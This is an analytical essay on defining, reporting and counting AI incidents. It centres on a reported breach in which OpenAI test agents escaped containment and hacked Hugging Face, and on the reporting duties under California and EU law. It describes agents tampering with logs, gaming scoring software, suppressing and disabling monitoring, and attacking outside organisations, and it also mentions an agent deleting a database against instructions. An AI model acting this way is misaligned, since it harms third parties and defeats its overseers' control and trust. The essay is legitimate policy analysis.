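The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's report puts its own detection a day before it informed Hugging Face. The two accounts may partly reflect different ideas of discovery, since a company can notice odd activity on its network before it realises that its agents have attacked somebody. The difference could matter in California, where the reporting deadline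 runs from discovery.

### The breach under each definition

The breach would easily qualify for the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harm and near harm and does not exclude testing. The OECD definition requires actual harm, but this can be harm to property and need not be serious, so breaking into a company's servers and copying its private code probably qualifies.

Under AIAAIC's definition, the breach became an incident no earlier than 16 July, when Hugging Face announced it, three days after the agents had stopped.

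The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is harder to apply. The breach did not kill anybody, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Two other kinds of harm on the EU's list are more plausible, though neither is certain to apply. The stolen code and the cost of repairs might amount to serious harm to property. If the five customer datasets contained personal data, the breach might also have infringed laws that protect fundamental rights, and the definition does not require such an infringement to be serious.

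Three of the four parts of California's definition of a "critical safety incident" clearly do not fit the breach. Nobody was injured, which rules out the parts on access to a model's weights and loss of control. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the scale of a catastrophic risk, which rules out the third.

That leaves deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July and found each uncertain. The table includes their arguments and some of the evidence that came out later.

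| Condition | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its developer | Agents tried to tamper with logs and trick the scoring software | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| It does so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet | The known deception may have served to raise a test score, not to avoid monitoring |
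| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skill and did not call for an attack on a real company | OpenAI had asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company for days without human direction | Financial losses were limited, and nobody suffered physical injury |

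When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators' finding about the logs strengthens the case for deception. Arnold and Llerena considered the catastrophic-risk condition the hardest to meet, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and this breach was far from causing mass casualties.

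Their argument is reasonable, but it may understate what OpenAI learned. The company found that its models could carry out one of the acts named in California's definition of catastrophic risk, against a real target and without being instructed to. A cautious developer could have filed a report on that basis, but deciding that the increase in risk was not "material" would also have been defensible.

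State officials said the breach did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI had no duty to report in New York or Illinois either, because those states' reporting rules were not yet in force.

The deadline creates another difficulty, because a developer may have to report an incident before it can establish that every condition is met, and the incident may turn out not to qualify. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report to California would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before the investigators published their finding on deception, though OpenAI may have known about the logs sooner.

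A later disclosure may fit California's definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is close to the law's wording on subverting a developer's monitoring, but the agents must also have used deception and demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An event that harmed no outside company could therefore be reportable in California even though the attack on Hugging Face was not.

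### Did EU law require a report?

The relevant EU duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law firm Freshfields identifies it as Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act. The Commission could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026, after the breach.

Lawyers disagree mainly about an exemption for testing. MLex (2026), a legal news service, explains that the Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not on the market or in service. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world. The Act doesn't make clear whether the exemption still applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems.

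On a narrow reading of the Act, OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). He also thought it a stretch to argue that an agent's escape from a test means its developer has put it into service.

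The Commission prefers a broader reading. One of its officials told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews noted that the platform operates globally and that the incident had affected customers in the EU.

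Some legal scholars also think the Act can apply. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues more generally that companies cannot assume that models they never release are outside the law.

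The narrow reading follows the wording of the exemption more closely, at least for the prototype, which OpenAI never meant to sell. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market. Accounts differ on whether it was. Arnold and Llerena contrast GPT-5.6 Sol with the "unreleased" model, while MLex describes the models involved as unreleased. If only one of the models was exempt, OpenAI might have had to report only part of a single attack.

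One argument for the broader reading is that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, and agents that attack a working company are in practice no longer in a closed test. But developers plan real-world tests, and OpenAI did not plan this attack. The Commission's approach would also make the duty to report depend on where escaped agents happen to go. If the same agents had broken into a company with no European business, OpenAI might have had nothing to report, although its failure to contain them would have been just as serious.

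Even if the Act applied, somebody would still have to decide whether the harm was serious enough. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about this threshold.

Still, the EU's system handles incomplete information better than California's. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a provider of a general-purpose model can send an initial report with what it knows and record what is missing. The full report also covers patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A full report on the Hugging Face breach might therefore have included the warning signs from May and June.

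### What OpenAI told European regulators

OpenAI notified the EU authorities without waiting for these questions to be settled. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters) that by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking incidents.

The Commission's AI Office reportedly sent the two companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls this an investigation, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, was less specific in public, telling a panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, external evaluation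 and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had not concluded that either company broke the law, and some of its questions may have been part of general supervision.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked for more information about how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, so the reports it already had were probably not enough to produce a reliable count.

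### Other incidents in 2026

The same EU rules may have applied to three other cases, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the law from the effect of companies' decisions. In the first, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes the second, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website in May. The third is an OpenAI security incident known as "RubyGems", which is also the name of a public library of software for programmers.

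| Case | When it became known | What the European Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | A notification and voluntary documents, which the AI Office reportedly found insufficient |
| Anthropic and three organisations | By 31 July, when the Commission was discussing it with Anthropic | Voluntary documents, which the AI Office reportedly found insufficient |
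| OpenAI and the German website | A public report appeared in early September, more than three months after the event | An incident report |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI | No formal incident report |

OpenAI's three cases reached the Commission in different ways. The wording of the EU definition was the same each time, so it cannot alone explain the difference. OpenAI may have judged the RubyGems incident less serious than the others, or its lawyers may have thought that the testing exemption applied. In either case, the company would have been deciding how to interpret an unclear rule. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had no formal report, but the statement doesn't settle whether the law required one.

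The German case also shows that a regulator and the public can learn about an incident at different times. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent a report. The Commission may have received it well before the public heard about the event, so the delay of more than three months applies only to the public.

OpenAI's agents also gained access to a Medicare portal in Australia, according to Bot Mutiny. Under the Commission's broader reading, the EU could not enforce its rules over an escape that affected only an Australian health system, because the escape would not affect the EU market.

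### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and other incidents. The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta did not sue to enforce the reporting duty in SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and lacked adequate safeguards or monitoring when it tested models it knew to be dangerous. These allegations don't depend on whether the breach was a critical safety incident, because a company can deceive the public about its safety practices without ever having an incident it must report.

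The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or at most a third.

The 80 may not all be reportable incidents, though. "Loss of control" could cover an agent that briefly reached a blocked website as well as one that attacked a company. OpenAI may also have left out minor events for good reasons. But outsiders cannot check this without a description of each case, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted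 messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. These are substantial disclosures, and some of them made the attorney general's complaint easier to write. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that openness would have this drawback.

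Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A single defendant would owe $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, only after 400 violations. The court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, depending on how the court counts violations.

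Other states also used their investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Investigators can ask about events that fall below any reporting threshold, but they must first know or suspect that something has happened.

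### How much depended on definitions?

Under California's definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the Hugging Face breach. If the state had required reports of any loss of control that harmed an outside company, the breach would have qualified on the facts known by 21 July, without OpenAI having to establish deception or predict a catastrophe.

In Europe, the definition mattered less than OpenAI's own decisions and the uncertainty over whether the Act applies to models that escape from tests. OpenAI notified the Commission about Hugging Face, although it could plausibly have argued that it didn't have to, and sent no formal report about RubyGems. A clearer definition of seriousness might have led it to treat the two cases more consistently, but only if the Commission had also settled whether the Act applied.

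Public disclosure was almost entirely voluntary. The incident-reporting rules in California and the EU require reports to authorities, not announcements to the public. OpenAI chose to publish a detailed account of one breach and to let outsiders examine it, but it also chose which week they would examine. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after AI agents break out. GovAI adds that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

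The warning signs before the attack are a harder test for any definition. A rule that covered near misses could have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when agents reached the internet without permission. It could have applied again on 27 June and 5 July. But OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' communications with one another. Staff had seen parts of the problem and fixed some of them. They might have reported a compromised internal system, but they could not have reported the agents' coordinated effort, which they had not yet recognised.

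## Could an AI incident be defined the way a fall is?

Developers and regulators could probably define one kind of AI incident the way ProFaNE defined a fall, but not every kind at once. Hospitals record infections, pressure sores and medication errors as well as falls, and they don't try to fit them all into one definition. "AI incident" is closer to "patient safety incident" than to "fall", because it can mean a chatbot's bad advice, a biased hiring tool or an agent that breaks into another company's computer systems.

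### What makes the fall definition easy to use

The ProFaNE definition is easy to apply because it uses plain words to describe an observable end state, regardless of the cause or the amount of harm.

A nurse who finds a patient on the floor can usually count a fall without having seen it happen. Harm from an AI system is often harder to observe. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model help somebody with a chemical or biological weapon but never learn what happened next, because any harm occurs outside the developer's own systems. If an incident is defined by harm, the developer may therefore be unable to tell whether one occurred.

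Many definitions of an AI incident also include a test of cause. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) mention a requirement that an incident would not have happened without an AI system. Their example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. Reports about it could fail the test because Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's staff would harm them even without the system. Gomez and colleagues had similar trouble when they tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. For psychological harm from chatbots, they found it impossible to say whether the harm would have happened without a particular conversation.

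The EU's definition of a serious incident shows why a definition is hard to apply when it sets a minimum level of harm or relies on legal terms. It covers serious harm to a person's health, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious". It also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Before a company could apply that part, somebody would have to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out how a breach would appear in the company's data. Hauer and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a definition of a fall that older people could use at home.

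### A draft definition

The following draft tries to give AI incidents the same features. It is only an illustration, and no organisation has proposed it:

> An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's action takes effect outside the limits its operator had set, whether or not harm follows.

The operator is whoever runs the system at the time. That may be a developer during a test, a company offering a chatbot to its customers, or a person running an agent on a home computer. Limits are the instructions, permissions and technical barriers in place before the action. An action takes effect when it changes or copies something outside the AI system, for example by deleting a file, sending a payment or submitting a form.

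*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 events involving AI agents, includes one that is easy to classify as an incident. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. This is the AI equivalent of tripping and landing on the floor. Anyone can see that the database is gone and that the agent was told to leave it alone, so nobody has to find out whether it misunderstood the instructions or disregarded them.

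The draft still requires some judgment about cause, because someone has to decide whether the AI system or a person acted. Kumar and colleagues marked the system's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Falls researchers rarely face this problem, because it is usually clear who fell.

### Six test cases

The table applies the draft to six cases. The visa form and the blocked attempt are invented.

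| Case | Did an action take effect? | Was it outside the operator's limits? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave OpenAI's test environment and break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, OpenAI meant to keep the test off the internet | Yes |
| An agent submits a visa form that a traveller wanted to check first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot gives harmful advice | Not by itself | Depends on the operator's rules | Usually not |
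| A hiring tool is biased against one group | Yes, it rejects people | Usually not | Usually not |
| A user makes sexual images of classmates with an app that allows it | Yes | No | No |
| A security control stops an agent from copying a file | No | The copying would have been | No |

The draft definition works best on the Hugging Face breach, because it doesn't require anyone to establish deception or catastrophic risk. It would also have covered the agents' unauthorised use of the internet on 26 May.

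In the visa case, a traveller asks an agent to fill in a form and leave it for her to check, but the agent submits it 20 times. This counts as an incident even if the consulate deletes the copies. If she had only told the agent to apply for a visa, the first submission would be within her instructions, and the other 19 would count only if a coder assumed an unstated limit of one. Most people would assume that limit, but doing so is a judgement about what she wanted, which an observer can't see.

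Harmful advice exposes a more serious gap. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down after it reportedly gave bad eating advice to people seeking help. The advice surprised Tessa's developers, so ProFaNE's word "unexpected" would fit this case better than "outside the limits". But Tessa only produced text, and any harm depended on what people did after reading it.

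A wider draft could treat every reply to a user as an action that takes effect, but it would cover far too much. If a shop told its chatbot to discuss only its products, every answer to a question about the weather would count as an AI incident. The wider draft would still miss bad advice that broke none of the operator's rules.

Some harm also builds up over many conversations. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot. They argue that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A definition based on one action cannot properly cover this kind of harm.

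The draft misses the biased hiring tool for a different reason. The tool ranks applicants as the employer set it up to do, so it stays within its limits. A single rejection rarely reveals the bias, so somebody has to compare many decisions to see it. Kumar and colleagues leave such tools out of their registry.

The draft's biggest weakness is how it handles misuse. Jiao and colleagues describe how students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. The draft does not count this case because the app did what its operator allowed. It would count the same harm to the girls if the students had tricked a chatbot whose operator banned such images.

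A company could therefore lower its count by loosening its limits, whereas a hospital can't change the floor that defines a fall. Companies do sometimes take advantage of how a rule is worded. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notification. Companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

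A partial remedy would be to add a few limits that apply to every operator, such as a ban on entering another organisation's computers without permission. This would cover a break-in by an agent whose operator had given it no rules, but it would cover few cases of bad advice or biased hiring.

### One definition or several?

Given these gaps, several narrow definitions would probably work better than one broad one. Each could describe an event that someone is able to observe. The rules below are again illustrations.

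| Event | Rule | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | An AI system's action takes effect outside its operator's limits | The operator, from its logs |
| Harmful reply about self-harm | A user seeks support, and a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | The chatbot's developer, from conversations |
| Unequal selection | Over three months, a hiring tool selects one group at less than a stated fraction of another group's rate | The employer, from applicants' records |
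| Sexual image without consent | An AI system produces a sexual image of a real person who has not agreed to it | The person shown, or the site that hosts the image |

The rule on self-harm comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who suggest that analysts start with a "monitoring question" instead of a general definition. The question has four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. An analyst who fills in all four has in effect written a narrow event definition, and has had to state choices that a phrase such as "AI incident" leaves open.

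A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's assistance. It would match few cases and leave out adults who died in the same way and teenagers who survived. They suggest counting the cases that match only part of the question, and revising the question if there are many.

The rule on unequal selection differs from the others because it describes a rate, not a single event. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach for what they call standing conditions, harms that continue at a low level across a large population. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people at the time, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reports would never stop if every such conversation triggered one, but without any reports regulators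 would not notice the problem getting worse. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies handle these harms as banks handle fraud losses, by setting a tolerable level and acting when the harms exceed it.

Separate definitions have drawbacks. Adding up unauthorised actions, harmful replies and biased hiring tools would give a meaningless total, and one event could appear under two headings. A fixed list would also omit types of incident nobody had thought of. A list drawn up in 2022 might well have left out agents that escape from a test and attack another company. A broad definition such as the AI Incident Database's therefore remains useful for finding new problems, even if it is a poor basis for measuring them. Wei and Heim consider it unclear whether reporting systems for AI should accept any possible incident, list the types they want, or set thresholds based on outcomes or behaviour.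 Of the three, a list seems best for counting, provided people can also report events that aren't on it.

### One incident or many?

A person who falls, gets up and falls again has fallen twice. Incidents involving AI agents are harder to count because agents can work in groups, repeat an action within seconds and run as identical copies for many users.

In the first of three invented cases, a breach much like the one at Hugging Face, 300 agents break into one company over three days and copy four collections of code. In the second, one agent submits one traveller's visa form 20 times in an hour. In the third, the same fault makes 20 travellers' agents each submit one form too early, on different days.

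| What counts as one incident | Breach by 300 agents | One traveller's form, submitted 20 times | 20 travellers' forms, submitted once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent that took part | 300 | 1 | 20 |
| Each completed action | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Each continuous episode | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Each underlying fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting agents makes little sense because the total depends on how the developer divided the work. If 30 agents had carried out the same break-in, it would look a tenth as bad. Counting completed actions has a similar problem. In the table, copying a collection of code is one action, but a computer log might record it as thousands of file transfers.

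Counting underlying faults is useful to engineers, who need to fix each fault only once. EU rules similarly require financial firms to combine related computer failures that share a root cause, according to Gomez and colleagues. But the cause may be unknown when somebody first records the incident, so the count could change months later. The count is also the same whether a fault affects 20 travellers or 20 million.

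That leaves the continuous episode, which *Whose Risks Count?* uses as its unit. It treats later lawsuits, fines and recalls as part of the original incident, but keeps separate occurrences apart, even those of the same kind. Its instructions are to leave records separate when in doubt, because a missed merge only creates a duplicate, while a wrong one erases an incident. This is reasonable for a database whose users read individual cases, but it tends to raise totals.

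Duplicates can make up a large part of an uncleaned count. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate records and merged 115 of them into others. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. For 2024, they found eight matches and one case.

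The AI Incident Database can record repeats without treating each as a new incident. McGregor and colleagues define a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. Each variant gets the original incident's number plus its own, so the 20 travellers' forms could be one incident with 19 variants. A researcher could then report a count of either 1 or 20. The scheme exists partly because editors could not investigate and classify thousands of nearly identical events by hand.

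Deciding when an episode ends is also difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, and the harm continued long afterwards because many children went into foster care. The draft definition avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on what the system did, not on how long the harm lasts.

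One workable rule would end an incident when the operator stops the unauthorised actions and restores its limits on the AI. If the actions resumed the next day, they would count as a new incident. But a company that took a month to notice a problem would then have one long incident, while a company that repeatedly regained and lost control of its agents might have ten. Operators should therefore also record how long each incident lasted, how many actions took effect and how many people or organisations it affected. ProFaNE dealt with a similar problem by asking researchers to report both the number of falls and the number of people who fell.

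### Should near misses count?

The draft counts as incidents some events that other definitions call near misses. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, give the example of a driverless car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are around. Under the draft this is an incident, because the car drove past the sign. The draft calls an event a near miss only if something stops the action before it takes effect.

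Dixon and Frase want governments to make companies report near misses as well as harmful incidents. They would leave reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event. The OECD, by contrast, puts near misses and hazards in one category.

Wei and Heim's main argument is that near misses differ from harmful incidents only in outcome. A regulator that sees only the harmful ones has fewer cases to learn from and finds out about new risks later. Near misses can also show which safeguards worked. Wei and Heim add that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events, and that aviation, nuclear power and construction have systems for reporting near misses.

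The objection is that near misses could overwhelm the people who have to report and read them. Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that reports of doubtful value swamp the system. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where staff already have to check large numbers of automated alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and security controls block one in 10,000. That would produce 1,000 near misses a day, or 365,000 a year. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in total in March 2026.

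A combined total could also hide an improvement in safety. Suppose agents make 100 unauthorised attempts in a month, and controls stop 60 of them. The company improves its controls, and the next month they stop 90 out of 100. Incidents have fallen from 40 to 10, but the total of incidents and near misses is still 100. A combined count can also exaggerate an improvement, as in the tai chi trial by Wolf and colleagues, where including near-falls made the exercise look more effective.

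The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the burden comes mainly from writing a full report on every near miss. Companies could count near misses separately, report routine blocked attempts as monthly totals, and write detailed reports only when luck alone prevented harm or only the last of several safeguards worked. Gomez and colleagues use a similar filter in their framework, which considers whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that affects other systems or countries.

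Hazards also need a separate count. Many of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated, such as an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's data. In 184 of the records, there were real consequences for somebody. Counting all 487 would make the total more than two and a half times as high, and much of the difference would reflect how hard security researchers had looked for weaknesses.

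### How to test a draft

A definition can seem clear to the people who wrote it and still confuse those who use it. Sidhu and colleagues list validating AI incident definitions as an open problem. The most direct test would be to have several people independently apply the definition to the same case files, then calculate kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

The coders should not have helped write the definition, and they should include the kind of staff who would use it at work. The files should contain clear incidents, clear non-incidents and plenty of borderline cases. For each file, coders would answer these questions separately:

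- Did an AI system carry out the action?
- Did the action take effect?
- Had the operator set a relevant limit beforehand?
- Was the action outside that limit?
- How many incidents does the file describe?

A separate kappa for each of the first four answers would show which part of the definition needs work. If coders agreed about effects but not about limits, the wording on limits would need rewriting. The last answer matters because two people can agree that an agent misused a visa form and still disagree about whether to count 1 incident or 20.

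Each element added to a definition gives coders another chance to disagree. If two coders agree on each of four elements 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on all four in about 66% of cases. This is a reason to keep a definition short and to expect coders to disagree when they apply California's rule on deception by a model, which combines several difficult conditions.

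Whether coders agree also depends on what the files contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that to understand an incident, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public databases seldom have these. Even with a clear definition, coders who see only a news story may disagree because it doesn't mention the limits the operator set. Researchers could separate the effect of an unclear definition from that of missing information by giving one group of coders news reports and another group full files on the same events.

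No published study appears to have tested a general definition of an AI incident in this way. Mengesha and colleagues came closest with a check that compared a language model's decisions and a human panel's decisions about which database entries matched two monitoring questions. The model differed from the people about as much as they differed from one another, but the sample was too small to prove much.

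Most published figures instead measure whether coders sort incidents into the same categories. Jiao and colleagues sorted incidents involving children by harm and by type of failure. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) sorted cases from the AI Incident Database by ethical issue and area of use. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified the causes of failures in services that run AI models. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classified responses to incidents, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified failures in measuring AI systems. Some of these studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and has the same maximum of 1.

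| Study | Cases in the agreement test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Alpha 0.73 for harm and 0.67 for type of failure; kappa 0.58 for possible worst-case harm |
| *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* | Not stated here | Alpha 0.94 on average, but 0.43 for AI in recruitment |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 300 | Kappa from 0.17 to 0.91 in a selection of categories |
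| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 | Kappa 1.00 |

The highest agreement scores come from small tests with narrow subjects. In *Evaluation Blindness*, the author and one outside engineer agreed on all 20 cases, but two coders who would disagree on one case in ten still have about a 12% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The study of AI services had only four categories of cause, and its raters had already refined their rulebook on a pilot sample. Testing a rulebook this way is good practice that anyone drafting an incident definition could copy.

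The lower scores are more informative. In the study of children, coders agreed least when the reports did not confirm whether harm had fully occurred and they had to mark a plausible worst case. Definitions that include potential harm require much the same judgement. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on types of failure as provisional because their alpha fell between 0.67 and 0.80, a range that by convention supports only tentative conclusions. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, the score for recruitment was low because one coder put AI-decided dismissals under recruitment and the other put them under supervision of staff, a disagreement that one sentence in the instructions could have settled.

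*When AI Fails, What's Next?* shows why raw agreement is not enough. Two annotators agreed on 97% of records about whether a response involved courts or law enforcement, and on 97% about whether it involved protections against conflicts of interest. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.91 for the first category and 0.17 for the second. Hardly any records concerned conflicts of interest, so the annotators mostly agreed that the category did not apply. Both chose it for only one record, and only one of them chose it for nine others. Reportable AI incidents may be just as rare among the events that a company's staff review, so a test of an incident definition could produce similarly high and misleading agreement.

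A second reviewer inspected every record in the Agent Incident Registry but could see the existing labels. A reviewer who sees a record already labelled "incident" may accept the label without much thought, so this check did not measure agreement, and Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic.

Finally, coders should apply an existing definition, such as the OECD's, to the same files. In the Queensland experiment with videos of falls, giving hospital staff a definition barely improved their agreement. A new definition of an AI incident might do no better, and without a comparison its authors could credit the wording for agreement that came from easy cases.

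## Would a shared definition make developers' incident counts comparable?

A shared definition would remove one reason developers' incident counts differ, but it would not by itself make the counts comparable, because companies also differ in how many incidents they notice, how many they report and how much people use their systems. Changing only the definition can even make a comparison less accurate.

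### What goes into a reported count

Four quantities determine how many incidents a company reports:

reported count = true events × share detected × share meeting the definition × share reported

"True events" are all events that a broad definition would cover, noticed or not. Each share applies to the events left after the previous step.

Suppose developer A has 100 events in a year and developer B has 200. Developer A detects 90% of its events but counts only those that caused harm, which is half of the ones it detects. Developer B detects only 30% but also counts near misses, so everything it detects meets its definition. Both report every detected event that meets their own definition.

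| | Developer A | Developer B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True events | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
| Reported, each using its own definition | 45 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Reported, both counting near misses | 90 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Reported, both counting only harm | 45 | 30 | 0.67 |

When the companies use separate definitions, their reports correctly show more incidents at B. A's narrow definition counts only the half of its events that led to harm, and this undercount happens to offset B's poor monitoring. If both companies count near misses, A appears to have 50% more incidents than B, although it really has half as many. If both use the narrow definition, the ranking is still wrong, assuming that half of B's events also led to harm.

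When both companies use the same definition and the same share of their detected events meets it, that share cancels:

B's count ÷ A's count = (B's true events ÷ A's true events) × (B's detection ÷ A's detection) × (B's reporting ÷ A's reporting)

In the example, this is 2 × (0.3 ÷ 0.9) × 1 = 0.67. The ranking would be correct only if Developer B detected more than 45% of its events.

The original ranking was correct only by luck. If A had used the broad definition and B the narrow one, they would have reported 90 and 30, and a shared definition would have brought the totals closer to the truth. It would also have left fewer possible explanations for any remaining gap. But nobody can tell in advance whether removing one error will reduce the total error without knowing something about the other errors.

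If the developers knew their detection rates, they could divide their counts by them to get 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 events for A and 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 for B. But B doesn't know about the events it missed, so it has to estimate its rate. It could plant test events in its logs and see how many its monitors catch. It could also compare two independent ways of finding incidents. If monitors find 60, customers report 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120. The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 are missing from both. This estimate will be too low if monitors and customers tend to catch the same conspicuous failures.

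Detection also depends on the kind of event. A company may miss most of its chatbot's bad advice but almost never miss an attack that shuts down a customer's servers. A shared definition limited to events that are hard to miss could therefore produce fairly comparable counts, even for companies with very different monitoring. But such events are rare, so it might take years to detect a difference between two companies' incident rates.

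### Why randomised trials suffer less

Falls researchers miss events too, but a randomised trial's rate ratio stays accurate as long as both groups report the same share of their falls. Random assignment helps keep those shares equal by spreading forgetful people and heavy users of health services about equally between the groups. A common procedure also helps, because researchers apply one definition and ask everyone the same questions equally often.

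Equal under-reporting cancels out in a ratio but not in a difference. In the earlier trial example, both groups reported 60% of their falls, so the ratio stayed at 0.77 but the difference shrank from 23 falls to 14. A health service that relied on the reported difference would underestimate how many falls the programme prevents.

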